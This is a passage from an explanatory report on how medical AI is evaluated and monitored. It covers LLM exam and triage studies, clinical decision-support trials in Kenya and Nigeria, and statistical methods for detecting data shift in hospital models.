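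Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The researchers then gave six models both versions of those 68 questions in March and April 2025. The results for three of the models were:

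| Model | Correct, original questions | Correct, altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) |

Scores for the other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) fell by 26 to 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on familiar answer patterns, which would make them unreliable with unusual patients.

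The altered questions may also be harder. Someone answering the original can look for the best option, but they have to rule out every alternative to choose "None of the other answers". Doctors might lose points too, but the study didn't test any. The drop is therefore good evidence that a model's exam score depends on the form of the question, but weaker evidence that the model can't reason. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length before answering, lost the least. Newer reasoning models may lose even less, but a high score on an ordinary exam can't show whether they do.

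### ChatGPT Health on emergencies and minor complaints

Triage is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the triage advice of OpenAI's health chatbot. The researchers tested the chatbot from 9 to 11 January 2026, the month it launched, when it used a version of GPT-5 mini.

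They wrote up 30 scenarios in two ways, once with symptoms and history only and once with measurements such as blood tests added. Each text had 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 960 responses. The chatbot had to pick one of four levels of urgency. Fifteen scenarios had a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
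|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48% | – | 52% |

The abstract by Ramaswamy and colleagues describes this as an inverted U, with the most dangerous failures at the two extremes. The table has that shape, but its emergency row is based on only two patients. Of the 33 responses that were not urgent enough, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The supplement also reports four classic emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. The chatbot sent these patients to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, it underestimated the urgency in 17 percent of responses, compared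 with 52 percent for the two in the table.

The errors therefore clustered in one kind of emergency, where the danger depends on how the illness is likely to develop. Sixteen variants of one asthma case can't show how the chatbot handles lung emergencies in general, but an average over all emergencies would hide this failure.

The errors among minor complaints were more widespread. Without measurements, the chatbot recommended more care than necessary in 61 of 64 responses, compared with 22 of 64 with them. It did so in 31 of 32 responses about a young adult with rectal bleeding from haemorrhoids. Telling someone with unexplained bleeding to see a doctor is much less serious than telling someone with a severe asthma attack to wait a day, although millions of unnecessary appointments would still be a burden.

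The test also found that a safety message offering help to people in crisis appeared erratically. For a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the text gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the text also included laboratory values and vital signs. In another suicide scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses with these measurements and in seven of 16 without them.

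### The same cases with newer models

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 basic texts to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, 82 percent of the models' answers were acceptable, compared with 80 percent of ChatGPT Health's answers to the same texts.

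The researchers also rewrote the texts in the way a patient might put them, without adding or removing any facts, and let the models answer in ordinary prose. The table covers the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's style | One of four letters | 21% |
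| Patient's style | Prose | 50% |

In the last row, every answer that counted as not urgent enough was advice to see a doctor soon. The models typically told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. Two language models graded the prose answers and scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Across all the cases in this format, 60 percent of answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first.

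Answering in prose doesn't always worsen scores. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues on a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. The effect of the format evidently varies with the case and the model. The models also produced a new response for each format, so the study can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

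The right answer is also uncertain. A clinician who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. That objection is easier to accept for the version that gives only symptoms. In the other version, the patient has low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and weak airflow, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cite guidelines that treat this combination as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of that version in 13 of 16 responses, while the newer models got it right in all 12 runs with the original instructions. This case seems to be the best-supported part of the original warning, and also the best evidence that not all models share the failure.

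Other products make different mistakes. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool for doctors and, as its title indicates, found that it leaned towards caution. A triage result for one product is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both use language models.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the record while the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for moderate concerns. For serious concerns, it opens a red alert that the officer must acknowledge.

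*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the introduction of the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, at 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each clinic access, and the study compared visits with and without the tool, almost 40,000 in total. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits had involved the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

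In the main period, from March, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than officers without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without. These are large absolute improvements, but by the panel's standards about half the patients seen with the tool still got treatment that was wrong in some respect.

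The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In February, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent and could have been due to chance. Officers left many red alerts unresolved, so Penda began coaching them individually and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. The clinics and the model stayed the same, so a hospital that bought the model without the coaching might see much less benefit.

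The study found no clear effect on patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records.

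A later trial, whose team included some of the same Penda researchers, used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. The tool still ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the true effect could be anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics; one clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group and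 9 percent of the control group.

The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, since treatment rarely failed in either group. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Experts again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher.

### Better records without better decisions

A trial in Nigeria suggests one reason ratings of records can improve more than patients' health. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026) tested a language model with health workers at two clinics in Kano from January to May 2025. The worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received the model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan. In 491 of the 660 visits,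 the doctor couldn't tell which version was which.

The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Academic physicians who read only the records preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the advice led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

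Neither a person nor a model can tell from the record alone what the health worker missed or left out. The model's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had noted, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'. Incomplete information was therefore a problem here, as it was for the public in the Oxford study, but not the main one.

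The health workers didn't filter out bad advice very well either. They followed about a third of the recommendations, and chose those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

These results don't refute the Kenyan ones, because the Nigerian workers had different training and Penda had spent months adapting its tool. But Penda's officers wrote longer notes when they used AI Consult, and the panel physicians saw only the notes. Better record-keeping may therefore explain part of the reduction in errors.

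### Undisclosed training data

Researchers can often check whether an X-ray model's training data included children or images from a certain scanner, but they can't do this for most language models. The companies behind GPT-4o and most other leading models have not published their training data. Meta hasn't published the training data for Llama 3 either, although anyone can download the model.

This makes it hard to say which cases a model's training data cover. Agweyu and colleagues write that most training data come from high-income health systems, so models may be ill-suited to the diseases, records and resources of poorer countries. That is plausible, but a clinic in Nairobi can't look up how many records like its own a model was trained on.

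It is also unclear whether a test is held out, because exam questions and their answers circulate online and a model may have learned from them. One way around this is to alter the questions, as Bedi and colleagues did, since the altered versions are unlikely to be in the training data. But a drop in the score can't show whether the model had memorised the originals.

Full disclosure would help, but it wouldn't settle what counts as a similar case. A new patient's age and blood pressure can be checked against a range, while the same asthma attack can be written as a textbook paragraph, a nurse's abbreviations or a worried message at night. The triage results changed with the wording and the form of the answer even when the medical facts stayed the same, so a model may handle a disease well in familiar wording but still do badly with an unfamiliar description.

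### What a hospital can test instead

A hospital can test a language model on its own cases without knowing what data the model was trained on. Penda, for example, built AI Consult so that it could also run on real records without showing staff its output. Such a test uses the hospital's own patients, abbreviations and drug list. It can't measure how staff will react to the model, which made a large difference in Kenya, so a trial with some of the staff is a sensible next step.

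Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with harmful advice in up to 3 percent of cases. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 responses with red alerts and rated 1.1 percent as unsafe and inappropriate, and another 3.1 percent as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two reviews covered different versions and different kinds of response, but if 1.1 percent of responses were harmful, reviewers checking 99 cases would find no harmful advice about one time in three.

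Using a second language model as the judge is cheaper than using physicians, but riskier. In Penda's study, the tool's estimated reduction in treatment errors was 22 percent when GPT-4.1 was the judge and 13 percent when physicians were. Korom and colleagues suggest the tool may have led officers to write records that language models rate highly. A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency.

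Stronger checks use information from outside the record. In a sample of cases, a second clinician can examine the patient, as in the Nigerian trial, or a laboratory test can show whether the diagnosis was right. These checks cost more, but that trial would have looked like a success without them.

For a chatbot that patients will use directly, Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing several wordings and answer formats, and reporting cases with and without measurements separately. They also propose test conversations with scripted patient answers, so that the model can ask questions before it gives advice. Scripts make the test repeatable, but they don't show how users forget symptoms or overlook the right advice, so a hospital would still need to watch real people use the chatbot. The results apply only to the version tested. ChatGPT Health didn't let users choose the underlying model,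 so a hospital that relies on such a product should find out how the vendor announces changes and keep its test cases ready to rerun.

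## Detecting a shift before outcomes are known

A hospital that uses a model to predict death within six months has to wait six months to check a prediction, but it has the patients' inputs and the model's scores on the same day. Many monitoring methods therefore compare a recent batch of patients with a reference batch, such as patients from the held-out data or from an earlier period when the model worked well. They raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain.

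*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many methods for detecting a shift before outcomes are known, and later medical studies have mostly followed its procedure. Whoever sets up the monitoring has to choose what to compare, which statistical test to use and how many false alarms to accept.

### What to compare

The simplest option is to test the raw inputs, such as ages and laboratory values. This works for a record with a few dozen entries, but even a small X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, and most tests become weak with that many. Researchers therefore usually compress each image first, for example with an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise an image in a few numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct it.

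Another option is to compare the model's outputs, such as predicted risks. The hospital already has these numbers, but comparing them reveals only shifts that change the predictions. Compressing the data in any way can hide a shift like this. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such cases are easy to construct, but suspect they are very rare when nobody is trying to deceive the system.

### Three ways to test for a difference

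The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two batches of patients on one value at a time, such as predicted risk. For every possible cut-off, it calculates the share of patients below the cut-off in each batch, then uses the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 60 percent of the reference patients have a predicted risk below 10 percent, compared with 48 percent of the new patients, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the gap must exceed about 9 points to be significant with 500 patients in each batch, or about 19 points with 100, so this 12-point gap is significant only with the larger batches. To test several values, researchers run the test on each one and apply the Bonferroni correction.

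Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many values at once. A formula called a kernel gives each pair of patients a similarity between 0 and 1, and the test calculates:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same distribution, patients resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a value chance alone could produce, the program shuffles the patients between the batches, say 1,000 times, and recalculates the result each time. If the real value is larger than 950 of the shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

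The third test trains a classifier to tell the batches apart, like the one used to estimate the divergence between two hospitals in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The classifier is trained on half of each batch and then sorts the patients in the other half. If the batches are alike, it will be right about half the time. If it sorted 115 of 200 patients correctly, the difference between the batches would be statistically significant.

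Researchers usually set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, so when nothing has changed, one test in 20 still raises an alarm. A hospital that ran one test a week would get two or three false alarms a year. A rate of 1 percent would reduce this to about one every two years, but the test would need data from more patients to detect a real change.

Rabanser and colleagues tried these methods on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They simulated shifts by, for example, adding noise, rotating the images or removing images of one class. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all types:

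| Images in the new batch | Model outputs | Raw pixels | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

Testing each of the model's outputs separately worked best on average, but its detection rate varied widely with the type of shift. With 100 images, this method detected strong noise 63 percent of the time, but the removal of images from one class only 7 percent of the time. Even with 1,000 images, it detected the removal only 40 percent of the time. This is discouraging for hospitals because removing one class resembles a prevalence shift.

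### Detection rates on retinal photographs

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested versions of all three methods on medical images in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from California and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy. For each simulated shift, the reference batch was a mixture of patients, while the new batch contained only one kind. The classifier did best overall. These are its detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

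| The new batch contains only | 10 photographs | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients of one ethnic group | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Photographs of merely adequate quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The batch sizes exclude the 1,000 photographs from each side that trained the classifier, so a hospital would need 1,100 new photographs, not 100, to detect the drop in quality 81 percent of the time. The extra training data probably also explains why the classifier did better here than in the older experiments, where it learned from half of an often tiny batch.

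Photographs too poor to interpret, which were absent from the reference data, were much easier to detect. The classifier needed only 100 photographs for training and about 50 for the test. At the other extreme, it needed 30,000 training photographs to detect the all-female batch 79 percent of the time.

How easy a shift was to detect was a poor guide to how much harm it would do. Failing to detect the all-female batch would hardly have mattered, because the model found 66 percent of the cases that needed a referral in both women and men. Patients with other conditions were the easiest group to detect, but the model found 82 percent of their cases, compared with 58 percent among everyone else. It was slightly less accurate at assigning their exact grade, at 84 percent compared with 87 percent. A shift towards white patients was easy to detect and worrying, since the model found only 54 percent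 of their cases.

### Small groups and harmless changes

The new batches in that study consisted entirely of one kind of patient. In a hospital, a group is more likely to grow from a small share to a slightly larger one. Suppose the share of patients with a chest drain rises from 2 to 4 percent, and the record shows who has a drain. The number of patients needed in each batch is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

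where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, known as 80 percent power. For a rise from 2 to 4 percent, n is about 1,140. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it is about 1,700. If the drain is one of 91 recorded items and the hospital tests them all with a Bonferroni correction, n is about 2,700. If the record doesn't show who has a drain, the test has to pick up the change from other features, which may take far more patients.

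Suppose a software update brightens every X-ray by half a standard deviation (half the typical spread in brightness between images). Comparing the average brightness of two batches would detect this with about 63 images in each. For a shift of a full standard deviation, 16 in each would be enough. But the model may be just as accurate on the brighter images.

The growth in patients with a drain can do more harm. If the model is right for 56 percent of them and 96 percent of everyone else, as in the earlier example, its overall accuracy falls only from 95.2 to 94.4 percent, but the number of errors among patients with a drain doubles. A test on batches therefore detects a slight change in every image, even a harmless one, sooner than the growth of a small group on which the model fails.

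A method's success at detecting large shifts is weak evidence that it can detect small ones. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulates two months of monitoring with 100 images a day. The method detects a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays, but that switch changes almost every image.

### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

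In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a naturally occurring shift, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived. For each batch, they combined compressed images with the outputs of a model that detects 14 findings, and used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to test for a difference. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay, even though the model's average AUC hardly changed.

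Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor the inputs as well as the model's performance. That is reasonable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but in their study the inputs also shifted without a measured loss of performance. Averaging may have hidden some losses. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averages over all 14 findings moved by less than 3 percent, while the scores for some individual findings changed more.

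The researchers also tested how many images the method needs by gradually raising the proportion of men in the new batch at different batch sizes. With 4,000 images per batch, a 40 percent increase was statistically significant, but with 500, no increase they tried came close to significance. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one may need months, and by then the warning may be too late to help.

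Sensitivity also depended on which group grew. With 4,000 images, a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30 percent. The young adults were the rarer group, at 6 percent of patients compared with 62 percent for the over-65s, but rarer groups did not always trigger alarms more easily. An increase in inpatients, the largest patient class, was easier to detect than an increase in the much rarer outpatients, and Kore and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. A hospital would need to simulate the shifts it cares about on its own data to know which ones its monitor can detect.

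### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. To detect shifts, they compared batches of the model's outputs using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. Applying MMD to the model's outputs had worked best on artificial shifts. For continuous monitoring, they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time.

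Over the whole study, the seven hospitals together received an average of about 500 new patients every two weeks, or around 70 per hospital. At that rate, one hospital would need about seven months to collect the 1,140 patients in the chest drain example.

The researchers found no shift when they treated the whole pandemic period as one batch, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long period provides more patients but can dilute a brief change, while a short one may contain too few patients to detect a subtle shift.

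Two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests in 2015, a standard example of a change in what a recorded value means, but the monitor did not detect a shift. It did detect changes at another hospital in how often staff ordered two other blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). These shifts coincided with a fall in AUC of 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and the BNP shift coincided with a fall of 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The margins of error for these falls reflect only repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of the larger drops in diagnostic groups with few patients. Even so, this is some evidence that a change in what staff order can matter more than a change in the test itself.

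Subasri and colleagues also updated the model when they detected a shift, which significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. But they needed outcomes to update the model and to measure the harm.

### Whether a detected shift matters

Rabanser and colleagues accidentally found a harmless shift in the standard collection of handwritten digits. Their shift-detection test found a clear difference between the training and test sets, which researchers generally treat as random samples from the same source. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, and those in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference had no worrying effect on accuracy. In another experiment, training and test photographs showed the same objects from opposite sides. The shift-detection test picked this up too, but the model's accuracy did not suffer.

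One proposed way to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones uses the classifier that tells the new batch of cases from the old one. It ranks the new cases by how confidently it assigns them to the new batch. Experts then label the top-ranked cases, and the hospital checks how often the clinical model was right about them. In experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases in the sample. A radiologist can label 50 unusual X-rays in an afternoon, but nobody can supply early labels for a model that predicts death within six months. The selected cases are also unusual by design, so the model may be less accurate on them than on new patients overall.

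Another approach is to measure the size of a shift instead of its statistical significance. The free software *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing batches using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Unlike a p-value, the distance doesn't keep shrinking just because the batches get larger. But the rise from 2 to 4 percent in the chest drain example gives a distance of only 0.05, so a small distance doesn't mean a shift is safe.

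### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods try to estimate the loss of accuracy directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes one called average thresholded confidence. It uses the model's confidence in each prediction, such as the probability it gives to the label it chose:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out patients with known outcomes. Suppose it is right for 940 of 1,000.
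2. Find the confidence level that 940 of these patients exceed, say 0.70.
3. Count how many new patients exceed the same level. If 860 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 86 percent.

The method can work even if some predictions above 0.70 are wrong. Perhaps 20 of the 940 confident predictions are wrong, while 20 of the 60 less confident ones are right. These two groups cancel out, so the estimated number of correct predictions is still 940 for the held-out patients. The estimate is useful at a new hospital if the two groups still roughly cancel out there.

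They may not. If 100 of the 860 confident predictions at the new hospital are wrong and 40 of the 140 less confident ones are right, the true accuracy is 80 percent, six points below the estimate. Shortcuts, such as the left-right markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, are especially dangerous because they can make a model very confident for the wrong reason.

The result is also an average, so it can hide clustered failures just as the original 94 percent could. A hospital could estimate accuracy separately for each recorded group, but the threshold would then have to remain valid for every group.

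### Disagreement between models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. As D'Amour and colleagues had found, many models can fit the same training data equally well and still differ on new cases. If plausible alternatives to the model in use start to contradict it, its predictions may have become unreliable. The method, called D3M, works in three steps:

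1. Train. The network's last layer learns a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. Random draws from this range give many alternative sets of predictions, and their average serves as the model's actual prediction.
2. Calibrate. The program takes a random batch of held-out patients and compares each alternative with the model's actual predictions. It records the disagreement rate of the alternative that differs most, then repeats this with many other batches.
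3. Deploy. It does the same with a batch of new patients. If the highest disagreement rate is among the top 5 or 10 percent of the recorded values, it raises an alarm.

Suppose each batch has 50 patients, and in 90 percent of the calibration rounds, the alternative that differs most from the model disagrees with it on at most 8 patients. If the alternative that differs most on a new batch disagrees with the model on 13 patients, D3M raises an alarm. If a scanner update alters every image but the alternatives still agree with the model, D3M does not raise an alarm, but a test on the images would.

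D3M doesn't need the training data once training and calibration are complete, which makes it easier to use where privacy rules restrict access to records. But it requires the special last layer, so a hospital probably couldn't add D3M to a vendor's finished model without the vendor's help.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, the tumour slides from Camelyon17, and a collection of everyday photographs that closely imitates an older one. The table shows detection rates with 50 new cases and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training at the hospital.

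| Method | Heart disease | Tumour slides | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of model outputs | 46% | 87% | 12% |
| Classifier that tells batches apart | 98% | 59% | 4% |
| Detectron | 82% | 96% | 83% |
| D3M | 69% | 99% | 74% |

The two disagreement methods were clearly better on the photographs, where the other two did about as well as random alarms. No method was best in every test. D3M's results for heart disease varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs, so the 69 percent figure is a poor guide to how any one installation would perform.

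The hospital test used records from general internal medicine wards and a model that predicts death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with more and more patients from other age groups. This model's performance clearly fell, and every method detected the shift.

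These results support the claim that D3M is less likely to raise an alarm over harmless change. They don't show that, in hospitals, it catches harmful shifts that simpler methods miss, since all the methods caught this one and comparing the patients' ages would have revealed it too. D3M also needs careful tuning, because setting one of its parameters high enough to detect every harmful shift makes it raise an alarm for everything else as well.

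### What disagreement can't show

Disagreement between models is a sign of uncertainty, but the model in use may still be correct. In the earlier example with blood values A and B, the two models make the same prediction for every patient at the old hospital and different predictions for every patient at the new clinic. An ideal version of D3M would raise an alarm whichever model was in use, even though the one that relies on B is still correct for every patient.

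The paper tries to prove that a large enough rise in disagreement between two models means lower accuracy. The proof assumes that the relation of input to outcome has not changed and that the frequency of any kind of patient changes by at most κ. An increase in disagreement then implies a loss of accuracy if it is at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error rate. But the patients about whom two models disagree are themselves a kind of patient, so their frequency can't rise by more than κ, and the condition as stated can never hold. This doesn't affect the experiments, but it leaves no guarantee that an alarm means lower accuracy.

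Nguyen and colleagues describe another case in which D3M fails no matter how many new patients are included. If the original model was poor, the plausible alternative models may already disagree with it so much on the old patients that a harmful shift doesn't raise the maximum disagreement any further. Training a more accurate model makes this less likely.

### Why every method needs an assumption

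No method can detect a pure concept shift without outcome data. Suppose two clinics have patients with identical records, but one clinic has a new treatment that prevents many of the deaths the model predicts. The model is right for 70 percent of patients at that clinic and 94 percent at the other. Any method that uses only inputs and predictions must give both clinics the same accuracy estimate, so the estimate is wrong by at least 12 percentage points for at least one of them.

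Even when the inputs or predictions do change, the same change can have different explanations. The invented sepsis alert, with its sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 90 percent, fired for 170 of 1,000 patients on its original ward. Suppose it fires for only 114 of 1,000 on another ward. If this is a prevalence shift, sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, and the new prevalence follows from the alert rate:

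0.114 = prevalence × 0.80 + (1 − prevalence) × 0.10

The solution is 2 percent. But the new ward may simply have fewer patients of the kind that triggers the alert, while an alert means the same as before. In that covariate shift, 47 percent of the 114 alerts are still correct, and 2.4 percent of the patients without an alert still have sepsis. The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions from the same 114 alerts:

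| Assumed shift | Patients with sepsis | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | 2% | 14% | 89.8% |
| Covariate shift | 7.5% | 47% | 91.8% |

More alerts without outcomes would make each estimate more precise, but wouldn't show which one is right. Knowledge of the ward might help. If the ward admits the same kinds of patient as before but an infection has stopped spreading, a prevalence shift is more plausible. Confirming the outcomes of even a few dozen alerts would help more, because 14 and 47 percent are easy to tell apart.

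### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should monitor AI tools using formal tests with known error rates, and should test separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen. They describe current monitoring as mostly manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

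For the data, the hypothesis to reject is that the old and new distributions are the same. For performance, it is

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ is the performance before deployment, M₁ is the performance now and τ is the largest loss the hospital will accept. If accuracy was 94 percent and τ is three points, the test raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that accuracy has fallen below 91 percent.

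Separating the two questions stops a hospital from treating every change in the data as a failure of the model. Fixed error rates also make it possible to compare monitors and to notice when a hospital runs so many tests that false alarms become routine. But the test on the data has no tolerance like τ. Two periods in a hospital are never exactly alike, so with enough patients the test will always find a difference. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, cites guidance emphasising that a hospital should link its monitoring to a declared response. Without one, staff may soon ignore alarms about trivial changes.

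Dolin and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Tests can be weak when the data have many variables, and the assumption of a stable relation between input and outcome usually can't be verified. The performance test needs outcomes, which may be late, expensive or unavailable. Their proposal covers only predictive models, not language models.

The order of the tests may be a bigger weakness. In this scheme, a significant change in the data triggers the performance test, followed by a search for the affected subgroup. Slightly more than half the time, a single comparison with 500 patients per batch would miss the rise from 2 to 4 percent in the share of patients with a chest drain. A hospital that waited for that alarm could miss the group's errors for months, so it seems safer to also check a sample of outcomes on a fixed schedule.

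## Warning that a single patient lies outside the training data

A test on batches can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but a doctor needs to know whether to trust the result for a particular patient. Novelty scores measure how unusual a patient's data are, abstention withholds uncertain results, and conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

### How a program scores novelty

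The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A network's last layer produces a number for each possible diagnosis (f₁, f₂ and so on), and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of diagnosis k = exp(f_k) ÷ [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …]

The program uses the softmax function to convert its scores for the possible findings into probabilities, and the largest probability is its confidence. For example, scores of 3 for fluid around the lungs and 0 for no fluid give a confidence of 95 percent. The program flags patients for whom its confidence is below a threshold.

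A model's confidence can rise as a patient moves away from the training data. Suppose a model uses one blood value, and the training patients had values from 4 to 16. Suppose also that the gap between the model's two output numbers is half of (value − 10). Confidence is then 73 percent at a value of 12 and 95 percent at 16. At 100, which is far outside the training range and possibly a typing error, confidence is almost 100 percent.

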